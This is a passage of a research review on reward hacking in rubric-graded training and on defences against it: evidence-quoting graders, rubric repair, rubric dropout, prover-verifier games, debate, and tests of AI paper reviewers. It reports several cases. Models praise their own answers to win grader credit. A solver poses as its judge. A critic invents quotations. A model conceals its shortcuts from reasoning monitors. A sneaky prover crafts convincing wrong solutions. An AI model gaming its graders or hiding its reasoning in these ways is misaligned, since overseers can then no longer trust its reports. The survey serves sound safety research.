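Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the small model learned the habit from the larger model's answers. If a few of those answers included praise for their own completeness alongside real content, the small model would have copied the praise, and the grader's credit would have reinforced it. In another run, the team asked the larger model to write a complete answer without telling it to maximise the score, and the small model learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and discuss performance, and got 30 points out of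 30. Marking the answers again lowered the mean score in that run from 0.68 to 0.36.

The method that largely avoided both habits starts from the small model's own answers. At each point in an answer, the larger model, which can see the rubric, indicates which words it would likely have written next. The small model is therefore never trained to reproduce a whole answer written to score well with the grader.

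### How the habit takes hold

To watch such a habit form, researchers need to know how a grader without the weakness would score the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made this possible in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding the weakness themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second grader detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They record the two parts separately, so they can see when the total reward rises but the rubric score does not.

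The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering health questions. They dated the start of the hacking to the point where the bonus clearly affected the average reward and self-praise was common among the top-scoring answers, which was step 478 for instructions and step 460 for health. In both runs, self-praise spread quickly over the next 100 steps. A developer who had tested the model at step 400 and found nothing wrong would have had little warning.

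The model mostly learned to exploit the other planted preferences, for certain words or a friendly closing line, between steps 68 and 116. Qwen3-4B produced self-praise in 95% of attempts when asked, so inability doesn't explain why that habit took longer to appear. But in the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise in answers that did the task well were only a little over half the odds in answers that did it badly. Rewarding good answers therefore discouraged self-praise at first. Features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones could spread along with the good answers, and the model began to exploit them sooner. This explanation fits all six runs in which hacking appeared, though six is a small sample. In two other runs, the model never learned to exploit the bonus.

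Self-praise did more damage on the tasks themselves than any other planted preference:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained without a bonus | Trained with the self-praise bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |

In both cases, the model ended up worse than before training. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which another model compares answers, the self-praising model from the instruction task scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus. The team suspects that the model doing the comparing shared some of the planted tastes. (The self-praising health model did lose ground there, with 8.5 against 10.6.)

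The planted bonus is cruder than a real grader's biases, because it always adds half a point and nothing offsets it. But in the study by Wang, Shi and colleagues, the model learned to vouch for itself without a planted bonus. CHERRL adds a plausible account of the timing, in which a habit can stay rare for hundreds of training steps and then become common.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an AI agent to find the starting point from the training records, without access to the separate scores. It placed the start of self-praise at steps 482 and 454, within six steps of the reference points. Simpler monitors, which looked at sampled steps one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. One self-satisfied sentence in an otherwise fluent answer is easy to overlook without comparing it with answers from earlier in training.

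Models may learn a general tendency to side with the grader, rather than a single habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more.

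### Making the grader quote its evidence

If a grader has to quote the passage that meets a criterion, it will find nothing suitable in an answer that only claims to contain a derivation. A simple program can check that the quotation appears in the answer. This takes little compute and leaves a record that a person can inspect.

But a quotation shows only that the answer contains the text. A grader can quote an invented statistic as easily as a real one, and it could have quoted the experiments that RebuttalAgent made up for its replies to reviewers. Quoting therefore guards against missing content but does little about false content, which was the main worry in the medical study. Wang, Shi and colleagues also used quotations only to re-mark answers after training. A model trained against a grader that demands quotations might learn to supply one plausible sentence per criterion, which would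 be harder than announcing success but might not be any more correct.

### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for holes in a rubric before a model trained against it finds them. One model writes a bad answer that still gets full marks, a second confirms that the fault is real and serious, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. In the paper's simplest example, the question asks for the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the system adds a criterion about the location.

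The team tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, up from 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. When the attacking model only described possible faults, without writing an answer that contained them, the figure was 71.7%. Small models trained on the repaired rubrics also did better than those trained on the unrepaired ones, as judged by GPT-4.1.

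This method directly addresses criteria that are missing or too loose, but it repairs one fault at a time, and a model in training will produce far more answers than the few rounds of attack do. It also can't repair a fault that its own judge misses, such as a false medical claim that the judge accepts as true.

### Changing the criteria at every step

When a rubric is fixed, a shortcut earns the same reward every time, so the model can easily learn it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of each rubric at every training step, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria. The grader scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. A stock summary that satisfies "well organised" earns credit only on the steps that include that criterion, whereas an answer that is better in many ways does well whichever criteria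 remain.

The team trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the reference judgement. The results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, were:

| Measure, according to the stronger judge | No dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: best score during training | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Medicine: average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
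| Medicine: criteria wrongly credited, steps 400–600 | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| Science: best score during training | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Science: average score, steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science: criteria wrongly credited, steps 400–600 | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, the grader wrongly credited more than a third of all criteria even with dropout. Smaller models gained less consistently, and dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none.

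Because the best scores were similar, a developer who stopped training at the right moment would do about as well without dropout. In medicine, the model trained without it peaked at 31.2 around step 240, above the later average with dropout. But the developer couldn't identify that moment from the training score, which kept rising long afterwards. Dropout is therefore useful mainly to developers who can't often check the model with a better judge. It adds almost no work, because the grader already marks every criterion and the program ignores some of the marks.

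Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement three times and each copy has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Otherwise, at least one copy still rewards the same shortcut. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together, which improved the scores further in both subjects and at every size.

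Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. If nearly all the criteria reward including something, a random half of them will too, and a false claim that no criterion covers still goes unpenalized. Dropout would probably also do little about answers that include statements like "this response meets the criteria", which apply equally well to whichever criteria remain.

### Penalising shortcuts in the model's reasoning

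Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes mention there that they are taking a shortcut. In a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google accidentally lowered the reward whenever the model did this. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model did not take fewer of them, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

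## Training with an opponent that argues for wrong answers

Developers often discover a grader's weaknesses only after a model has exploited them. They can look for those weaknesses deliberately by rewarding a second model, or the same model in a second role, for getting the grader to accept false claims. Each success gives the grader an example of a convincing wrong answer. If the grader learns to reject such answers, a model trained to win its approval has fewer ways to do so without being right, and approval becomes better evidence of correctness.

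*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a game between two neural networks. In one task, a verifier had to decide whether a picture contained a blue plus sign, while a more powerful prover always argued that it did. After training, the prover sent coordinates and the verifier checked that spot. If the picture had no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. The prover's messages were useful even though it was not rewarded for honesty. Verifiers that trained with a fully cooperative prover were easy to deceive.

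Anil and colleagues proved that the game goes wrong if the prover settles on a strategy before the verifier does. The prover then does best by revealing nothing, because any informative message would also help the verifier recognise false claims. If the verifier first commits to a good rule, such as "show me where it is", the prover can satisfy that rule only when the claim is true.

### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

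At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to school arithmetic in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. One language model played both the helpful prover and the "sneaky" one, depending on its prompt. A much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. The team knew the right answer to every problem.

| Player | What training rewards |
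|---|---|
| Helpful prover | Correct solutions that the verifier scores highly |
| Sneaky prover | Wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly |
| Verifier | Scoring correct solutions above wrong ones |

A problem from *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) can show how a round works. People borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today. How many did they borrow in total? The answer is 42 + 126 = 168.

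The round begins with the verifier, which trains on correct and wrong solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then writes a batch of solutions in each role. Suppose that each batch contains the same three solutions, with these invented scores:

| Solution | Verifier's score, compared with the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
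|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 42 = 126, and 42 + 126 = 168 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 × 42 = 126, so the total is 126 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 42 + 126 = 168, and 168 + 42 = 210 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Any solution that scores no better than average gets a reward of −1, whatever its answer. A solution that scores above average gets a reward equal to the difference if its answer fits the prover's role, and a penalty of the same size if it doesn't. So the sneaky prover learns to stop at 126 rather than add 42 twice. In the next round, the verifier trains on solutions like this one and learns that they are wrong. If it starts checking whether the last step answers the question, the sneaky prover has to make a different kind of mistake to keep scoring well.

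The mistakes in Kirchner and colleagues' examples become subtler in later rounds. In an early round, a sneaky solution added 45 and 90 to get 110 and converted three hours to 150 minutes. A later one was for a problem about two flatmates splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, where a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. Its only mistake was to divide 1,150 by 400 and get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates would buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

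### Easier to check, but less accurate

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. So rewarding correctness alone can make a model more accurate while making its mistakes harder to catch.

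The game avoided this. In the main test, 75 people judged solutions from different stages of training, and the team kept 15,983 judgements after dropping four people who did no better than chance. As training went on, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people judged its solutions about as well as they judged the original model's, which had learned from human-written mathematics and solved far fewer problems.

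The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. In a pilot study, ten people had a minute to judge each one, and their accuracy fell from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have become tired or careless. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. If the solutions caused the decline, the training produced a sneaky prover that got better at fooling people as well as a helpful prover whose work they could check.

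The verifier did become harder to fool. New sneaky provers trained against it needed more and more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. A verifier one hundredth the size of the prover resisted every attack after the first round, although the attacks were limited to 8,000 training steps. But training became unstable with a verifier one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover of the same size can easily predict its mistakes.

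If sneaky solutions have a recognisable style, a verifier can also learn to reject them for that style without checking the arithmetic, so an opponent is most useful when its wrong answers look like right ones. In early rounds, a tiny classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart almost perfectly, but by the last round its accuracy was close to chance. With a different reward, which gave a fixed penalty for any answer that didn't suit the prover's role, the solutions remained easy to tell apart and the verifier didn't improve consistently.

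Kirchner and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". According to Kim and Lee, the model from the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. The models came from the GPT-4 family and the problems are trivial for current models, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the reason for the gap still matters. The same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation, and a rough calculation that helps a model find an answer may be hard for anyone else to follow. The two provers also shared one set of parameters, so learning to write wrong solutions may have made the helpful prover worse.

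### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee gave the two jobs to different models. A solver trains only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites its solution so that a small verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator tries to make wrong answers convincing, as before.

When the solver is wrong, the translator still has to give the wrong answer. If training rewarded it for making that answer convincing, it would learn to defend mistakes, so Kim and Lee reverse part of the reward in these cases. An explanation that the verifier scores above average loses points, and it loses more the higher it scores. But an explanation at or below the average loses a larger fixed amount, whether or not the solver was right. The translator therefore has no reason to make a wrong answer as convincing as possible, or to make it unconvincing.

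They tested the system with Llama 2, a small model from 2023, on 1,024 arithmetic problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The accuracy gap with the original game is less informative because Kim and Lee's version of that game differed from Kirchner and colleagues' in several ways. The prover in Kim and Lee's version also could not reason before writing the explanation, which they say may have been another main cause of that version's low accuracy.

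They also didn't test whether people could check the explanations, and the library problem gives some reason to doubt that they could. After eight rounds, the honest translator wrote that people borrowed 42 books yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, then gave the answer as 168. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and gave the answer as 126. The honest explanation had become shorter, but it had dropped the final addition, 42 + 126, which would show a hurried reader why 168 was right.

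### Two models arguing before a judge

In the prover-verifier game, the verifier sees one solution at a time and learns from known answers, but many important questions have no known answer to train on. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for such cases. Two models argue for opposing answers, a person or a weaker model decides which model won, and training rewards the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

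*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second objects to one step, saying it relies on a software library that doesn't behave as the first model claims. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to look up the version number. A person who could never have reviewed the whole program can settle the dispute if the second model can find the faulty step.

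### An error that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that an equally expert opponent couldn't locate. They called such arguments obfuscated.

Prime numbers give a clean example. Suppose a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two different large primes. A quick test tells both debaters that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and argues as follows:

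1. If it had factors, one of them would lie between 2 and its square root.
2. Divide that range into ten parts.
3. The first part contains no factor, nor does the second, and so on up to the tenth.

Exactly one of the ten claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one without finding the factor. A random challenge has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the false claim. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen part into ten smaller parts and makes the same claim about each. After three rounds, the honest debater has picked the false claim every time in only 1 of 1,000 debates (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). In the other 999, the judge checks a small claim and finds it true.

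The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. A dishonest opponent could answer a correct proof by insisting that it must contain an error somewhere. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who doubts it but can't point to an error. In the prime-number example, it is unusually easy to tell that the argument is wrong, because the honest debater can point to the test. Barnes and Christiano found no such sign in the physics arguments.

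Such an argument is easy to defend even though both debaters know its conclusion is false. Spot checks will catch its error only if the argument is short enough for them to cover most of it, or if reaching a false conclusion would require many errors.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, a prover still divides the argument into steps, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only has to state how likely each step is to be true instead of finding the error. The prover then picks a step and says whether the estimate is too low or too high. If the prover is right, it gains points equal to the size of the estimate's error. If it is wrong, it loses that many, and the estimator's score is always the opposite of the prover's. The prover then divides the chosen step further, and the estimator's new probabilities have to be consistent with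 the old ones. In the last round, a person judges a simple claim directly.

In the prime example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten. When the claim is false, it loses 0.9. On average, it gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover no longer benefits from hiding the error, even though the estimator never finds it. If all ten claims were true and the prover knew that, it would gain 0.1 every time.

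But 0.1 is a small penalty for a dishonest estimator. Suppose all ten claims are true and the estimator insists that exactly one is false, without saying which. Each estimate is off by only 0.1, but together the estimates imply that the whole argument fails. Increasing the rewards from round to round helps an honest prover recover its losses only if small doubts about the steps can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

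Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability and measure it with a number, ρ (rho). If each step has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

When an argument needs all ten of its steps to be correct, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can add up to certain failure. The paper's example of a more stable argument is one claiming that most studies find a drug effective, where two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

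Under the main theorem, an honest prover with a stable argument earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. A dishonest prover can earn at most that amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin, as long as the estimator has somewhat more computing power. With three levels, the honest prover's minimum is 1/256 if ρ is 4 but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10, a reward so small that it would take a great many debates to detect.

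The first half assumes that the prover can answer every question its argument raises, down to the smallest step. The scheme also relies on people to judge the simplest claims correctly. If the prover can find only unstable arguments, the judge will reject a correct answer, but the protection against dishonest provers remains. It is sensible to risk rejecting correct answers rather than accepting wrong ones, but the scheme excludes many mathematical proofs, where one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check those proofs separately.

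By the paper's formula, the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each step added to a split, so the prover can divide a claim into only a few steps at a time. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructs it using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The theorem holds on average over many questions, so it does not guarantee the right verdict in any single debate. The paper's first version, from 2025, contained an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects with a new definition of stability. Experiments with language models are still to come.

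### Does debate help people judge?

In early experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate the answers to hard questions about a long text, for judges who had too little time to read it properly. Reading one or two turns of debate did not make the judges significantly more accurate.

Later studies were more positive. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judges and let the debaters quote from it. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models also helped human judges, especially when the debaters were more persuasive. But the debaters in both studies could see evidence that the judges couldn't, so some of the benefit probably came from the quotations. The studies therefore don't show that debate helps people check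 an argument when they already have all the evidence.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave neither side special access. Their 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. Most then read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued for each statement, before choosing again. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the true statement in some cases and the false one in others.

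| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, in groups that later discussed it | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first change was statistically significant. That group had started below 50%, and people who were guessing would have moved closer to 50% on a second try anyway. With around a hundred people in the group, 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. Still, guessing again wouldn't have taken them past 50%, and the second group improved by a similar amount.

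Confidence after a debate was also a sign of accuracy. Of all the people in the first two rows, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% sure of their choice. The rehearsed eyewitnesses had shown the opposite pattern, perhaps because they hadn't heard the case against their identification before they became certain.

Debate helped AI judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most other models' accuracy hardly changed. A developer who replaces human judges with a cheap model therefore can't assume that the model will benefit from debate as people seem to.

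*Confirmation bias* (2025), by Recchia and colleagues, raises a harder problem. People who oversee AI usually see its answer first and know that it is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." The team tested ways of helping such judges in two studies and found it difficult to help them meaningfully. It is hard to judge more accurately than by simply trusting the AI. If a system is right 80% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer is also right 80% of the time, but accepts all the wrong answers. An opponent has to make this judge doubt the wrong answers without raising as many doubts about the right ones. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people saw the two statements on equal terms, which probably made it easier for them to change their minds.

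### When an opponent restores the link with correctness

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair wrote an answer and defended it. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model gave a verdict.

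In three pairs, the critic lowered the judge's false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, compared with hearing only the defence. Judges rejected about as many correct answers as before, so the ratio of the two pass rates improved. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and once it had spoken, the judge checked the answer much less often and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic helps only if it knows something the judge doesn't, such as an input that makes the program fail, and the judge tries that input.

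Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a critic that was rewarded whenever the judge rejected an answer, even a correct one. A Gemini model worked on hard mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions. The judge did not learn from its mistakes, and training did not use the true answers. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique, and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

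| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak. Without the critic, the solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of solutions. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With the critic, this behaviour did not become common, and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. Part of the difference may come from slower training, because the learning rate was four times lower with the critic.

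Like the solver, the critic argued dishonestly. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and put its accusations in capital letters. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the team capped its critiques at 150 words or fewer. A critic that can win by bluffing teaches the solver nothing about mathematics, and it can persuade the judge to reject correct claims as easily as wrong ones.

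An opponent therefore helps when it can find the fault in a wrong answer and show the judge a problem that a correct answer wouldn't have, such as a failed test or a misquoted document. If neither debater can find the fault, or it lies in something the judge can't inspect, the more persuasive side may win whether or not it's right. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing beforehand whether an opponent will help, by measuring whether it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks what it says. This requires problems with known answers, even if the system will later work on problems without them.

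## How to tell a more correct claim from a better defended one

Critics may accept more claims than before for any of three reasons: more of the claims are correct, critics accept correct claims more often, or they accept wrong claims more often. The acceptance rate combines these effects, but a little algebra can separate them.

Let p be the share of claims that are correct, s the share of correct claims that critics accept, and f the share of wrong claims they accept (the false acceptance rate). Then

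acceptance rate = ps + (1 − p)f

With 0 for the values before a change and 1 for those after it,

change in acceptance = (p₁ − p₀)(s₀ − f₀) + p₁(s₁ − s₀) + (1 − p₁)(f₁ − f₀)

In an invented case, an AI assistant leads authors to correct some of their mistakes, so p rises from 0.60 to 0.65. It also makes every claim harder to fault, so s rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and f from 0.30 to 0.70. Acceptance goes from 66% to 86.25%, a rise of 20.25 points:

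| Source of the rise | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| More claims are correct | 0.05 × 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Correct claims pass more often | 0.65 × 0.05 | 3.25 |
| Wrong claims pass more often | 0.35 × 0.40 | 14.00 |

The authors make fewer mistakes, but people who rely on the critics are worse off, because the share of accepted claims that are correct has fallen from 82% to 72%.

How much a correction improves a claim's chance of acceptance depends on the critics. If they accept correct and wrong claims equally often, s₀ − f₀ is zero, and fixing a mistake does not improve that chance.

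The split also depends on the order of the calculation. The formula above uses the critics' old pass rates to calculate the effect of the corrections. At the new rates, the same corrections account for only 1.25 points (0.05 × 0.25), and the higher pass rate for wrong claims accounts for 16. Either version is legitimate, as long as the person reporting it says which one they used.

The share of wrong claims that critics accept, f, can also rise without any claim becoming better defended. Suppose 40 claims are wrong and critics accept 12 of them, or 30%. The writers then correct ten that critics would have rejected. Critics still accept the same 12, but only 30 wrong claims remain, so f rises to 40%. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of RLHF by using the same set of questions for both rates.

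### Five tests

To use the formula, someone has to estimate p, s and f. Five kinds of test can help:

| Test | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the evidence and change the presentation | The combined effect of changes in s and f | Doesn't show which of the two changed |
| Keep the presentation and plant a flaw | The gap between s and f | Planted flaws may not resemble real ones |
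| Ask better critics that nobody has optimised against | p, roughly | They may share the first critics' blind spots |
| Check outcomes, such as hidden tests or replications | p, and then s and f | Slow, expensive and often unavailable |
| Follow up the known limitations | How many objections disappeared without a repair | Misses limitations that nobody listed |

Yang and colleagues used the first test when they reworded papers without changing the experiments. If the rewording also left the main claims unchanged, then p stayed the same and any gain must have come from s or f.

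### Planting flaws in published papers

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used the second test on 133 papers accepted at AI and language technology conferences. They describe a paper's research logic as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a finding. A careful reader can check most of this chain without knowing the field's latest work, because the results and the claims are in the paper.

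A program using GPT-4o-mini mapped each paper's chain, broke one link at a time, and edited the text to match. These examples are slightly simplified:

| Broken link | Original | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A speech model outperforms text-only models and earlier speech models | It outperforms all existing models |
| Conclusion | A method raised accuracy by 5% | It raised accuracy by 5%, and by as much as 7% in a result that the experiments don't contain |
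| Result | ChatGPT scored 0.907 for consistency | It scored 0.807, which no longer fits the conclusion |

This produced 391 flawed versions, about three per paper. Another program made 540 harmless versions by switching between British and American spelling, changing active sentences to passive, adding small language errors or rearranging the layout. The harmless versions are needed for comparison because an AI reviewer's output can change a lot even when the paper's substance doesn't. After a harmless edit, only 27% to 57% of the distinct points in the original and new reviews appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. A lower score for a flawed paper is therefore little evidence that the reviewer responded to the flaw, unless harmless edits lower the score by less.

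Dycke and Gurevych compared the review of each altered paper with the review of the original. They counted the comments about research logic, measured the share of positive statements, and recorded the overall score. A reviewer that detects a flaw should write more about the logic, praise the paper less, and score it lower. They ranked 12 AI reviewers, including general models with simple instructions, a team of models that discuss the paper, and two models other researchers had trained on peer reviews. None reacted significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits on any of the three measures.

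To check that their method could detect a reaction, they also simulated a reviewer that always noticed the flaw, by adding a comment about it to real reviews and lowering the scores. The difference was significant on all three measures. On a summary scale that divides the effect of the flaws by the usual variation after harmless edits, the simulated reviewer scored 1.70 and the best real reviewer scored 0.13.

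For flaws of this kind, s₀ − f₀ was close to zero. Correcting an exaggerated finding, or adding one, would have made almost no difference to how these reviewers judged a paper.

The flaws were often mild, however. Three researchers checked a sample of the edits and judged that 90% made the paper less sound, but they often disagreed about which ones (their agreement was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One inflated sentence in an otherwise good paper may not deserve a lower score, and Dycke and Gurevych did not test whether human reviewers would have lowered their scores. They argue that an AI reviewer that ignores these flaws will also miss flaws in real papers, but it might still catch real flaws if those are bigger.

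They also cite an earlier study in which GPT-4o-mini found about 40% of the known errors in papers. They think those errors were easier because a model can recognise, for example, a wrong version of a standard formula from memory. Part of the difference may come from measurement, since the earlier study measured whether a review mentioned the error, and a review can do that without becoming more negative overall. The models are now old, so the study is more useful as a design to repeat than as a guide to current AI reviewers.

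### Papers with no experiments behind them

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) went further in *BadScientist* and had GPT-5 fabricate whole papers on AI topics. It invented the results, drew the graphs and wrote the text without running any experiments. For each paper, it used one of five strategies for making the work convincing, or all five together. Three AI reviewers (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored each paper, and the team averaged their scores.

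They set the passing score using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. At a score of 7, the AI reviewers accepted roughly the same share of real papers as the conference had, about 32%. They also tried a lower passing score of 6.67, above which real papers had at least an even chance of acceptance by the conference.

| Strategy | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
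|---|---|---|---|
| Report extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Choose favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Add elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

At the stricter cut-off, the AI reviewers accepted every kind of fabricated paper at least as often as real submissions, and those with extraordinary gains about twice as often. For papers with extraordinary gains, the ratio of pass rates is therefore below 1, and acceptance would be a reason to trust such a paper less. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, because a forger can report whatever result is most impressive, while many real submissions honestly reported modest results. But a conference faces the same problem if some of its submissions are forged.

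The reviewers often accepted papers they had doubts about. When o3 raised an integrity concern, it still gave the paper a passing score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the strategy. For o4-mini, the figure was 50% to 100%, but each percentage is based on only a handful of papers because it rarely raised concerns.

Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to label each paper as supported or at risk of fabrication and quote lines as evidence, as well as write a review. They tested this on 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones. Reviewers raised a concern about 86% of the papers, up from 57%, but acceptance at the stricter cut-off also rose from 28% to 44%.

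The team calls this paradoxical and takes it as a sign that the warnings hardly affect the scores. But if the figures cover the whole set, half of which was real, then by the formula the 16-point rise in acceptance could come from a 32-point rise for real papers alone, a 32-point rise for fabricated papers alone, or smaller rises for both. The first would be an improvement. We can't tell which happened because the team doesn't give separate acceptance rates for real and fabricated papers.

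They also conclude that detection was barely better than chance. That is true of two of the reviewers, but o3 did better when it wrote a review and a label together. It flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones, so a real paper was about three times as likely to be cleared as a fabricated one (55% against 18%). That is useful information, though the score barely reflected it. Rejecting every flagged paper would stop most of the fabrications but also nearly half of the real papers. When o3 only had to detect fabrication, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones.

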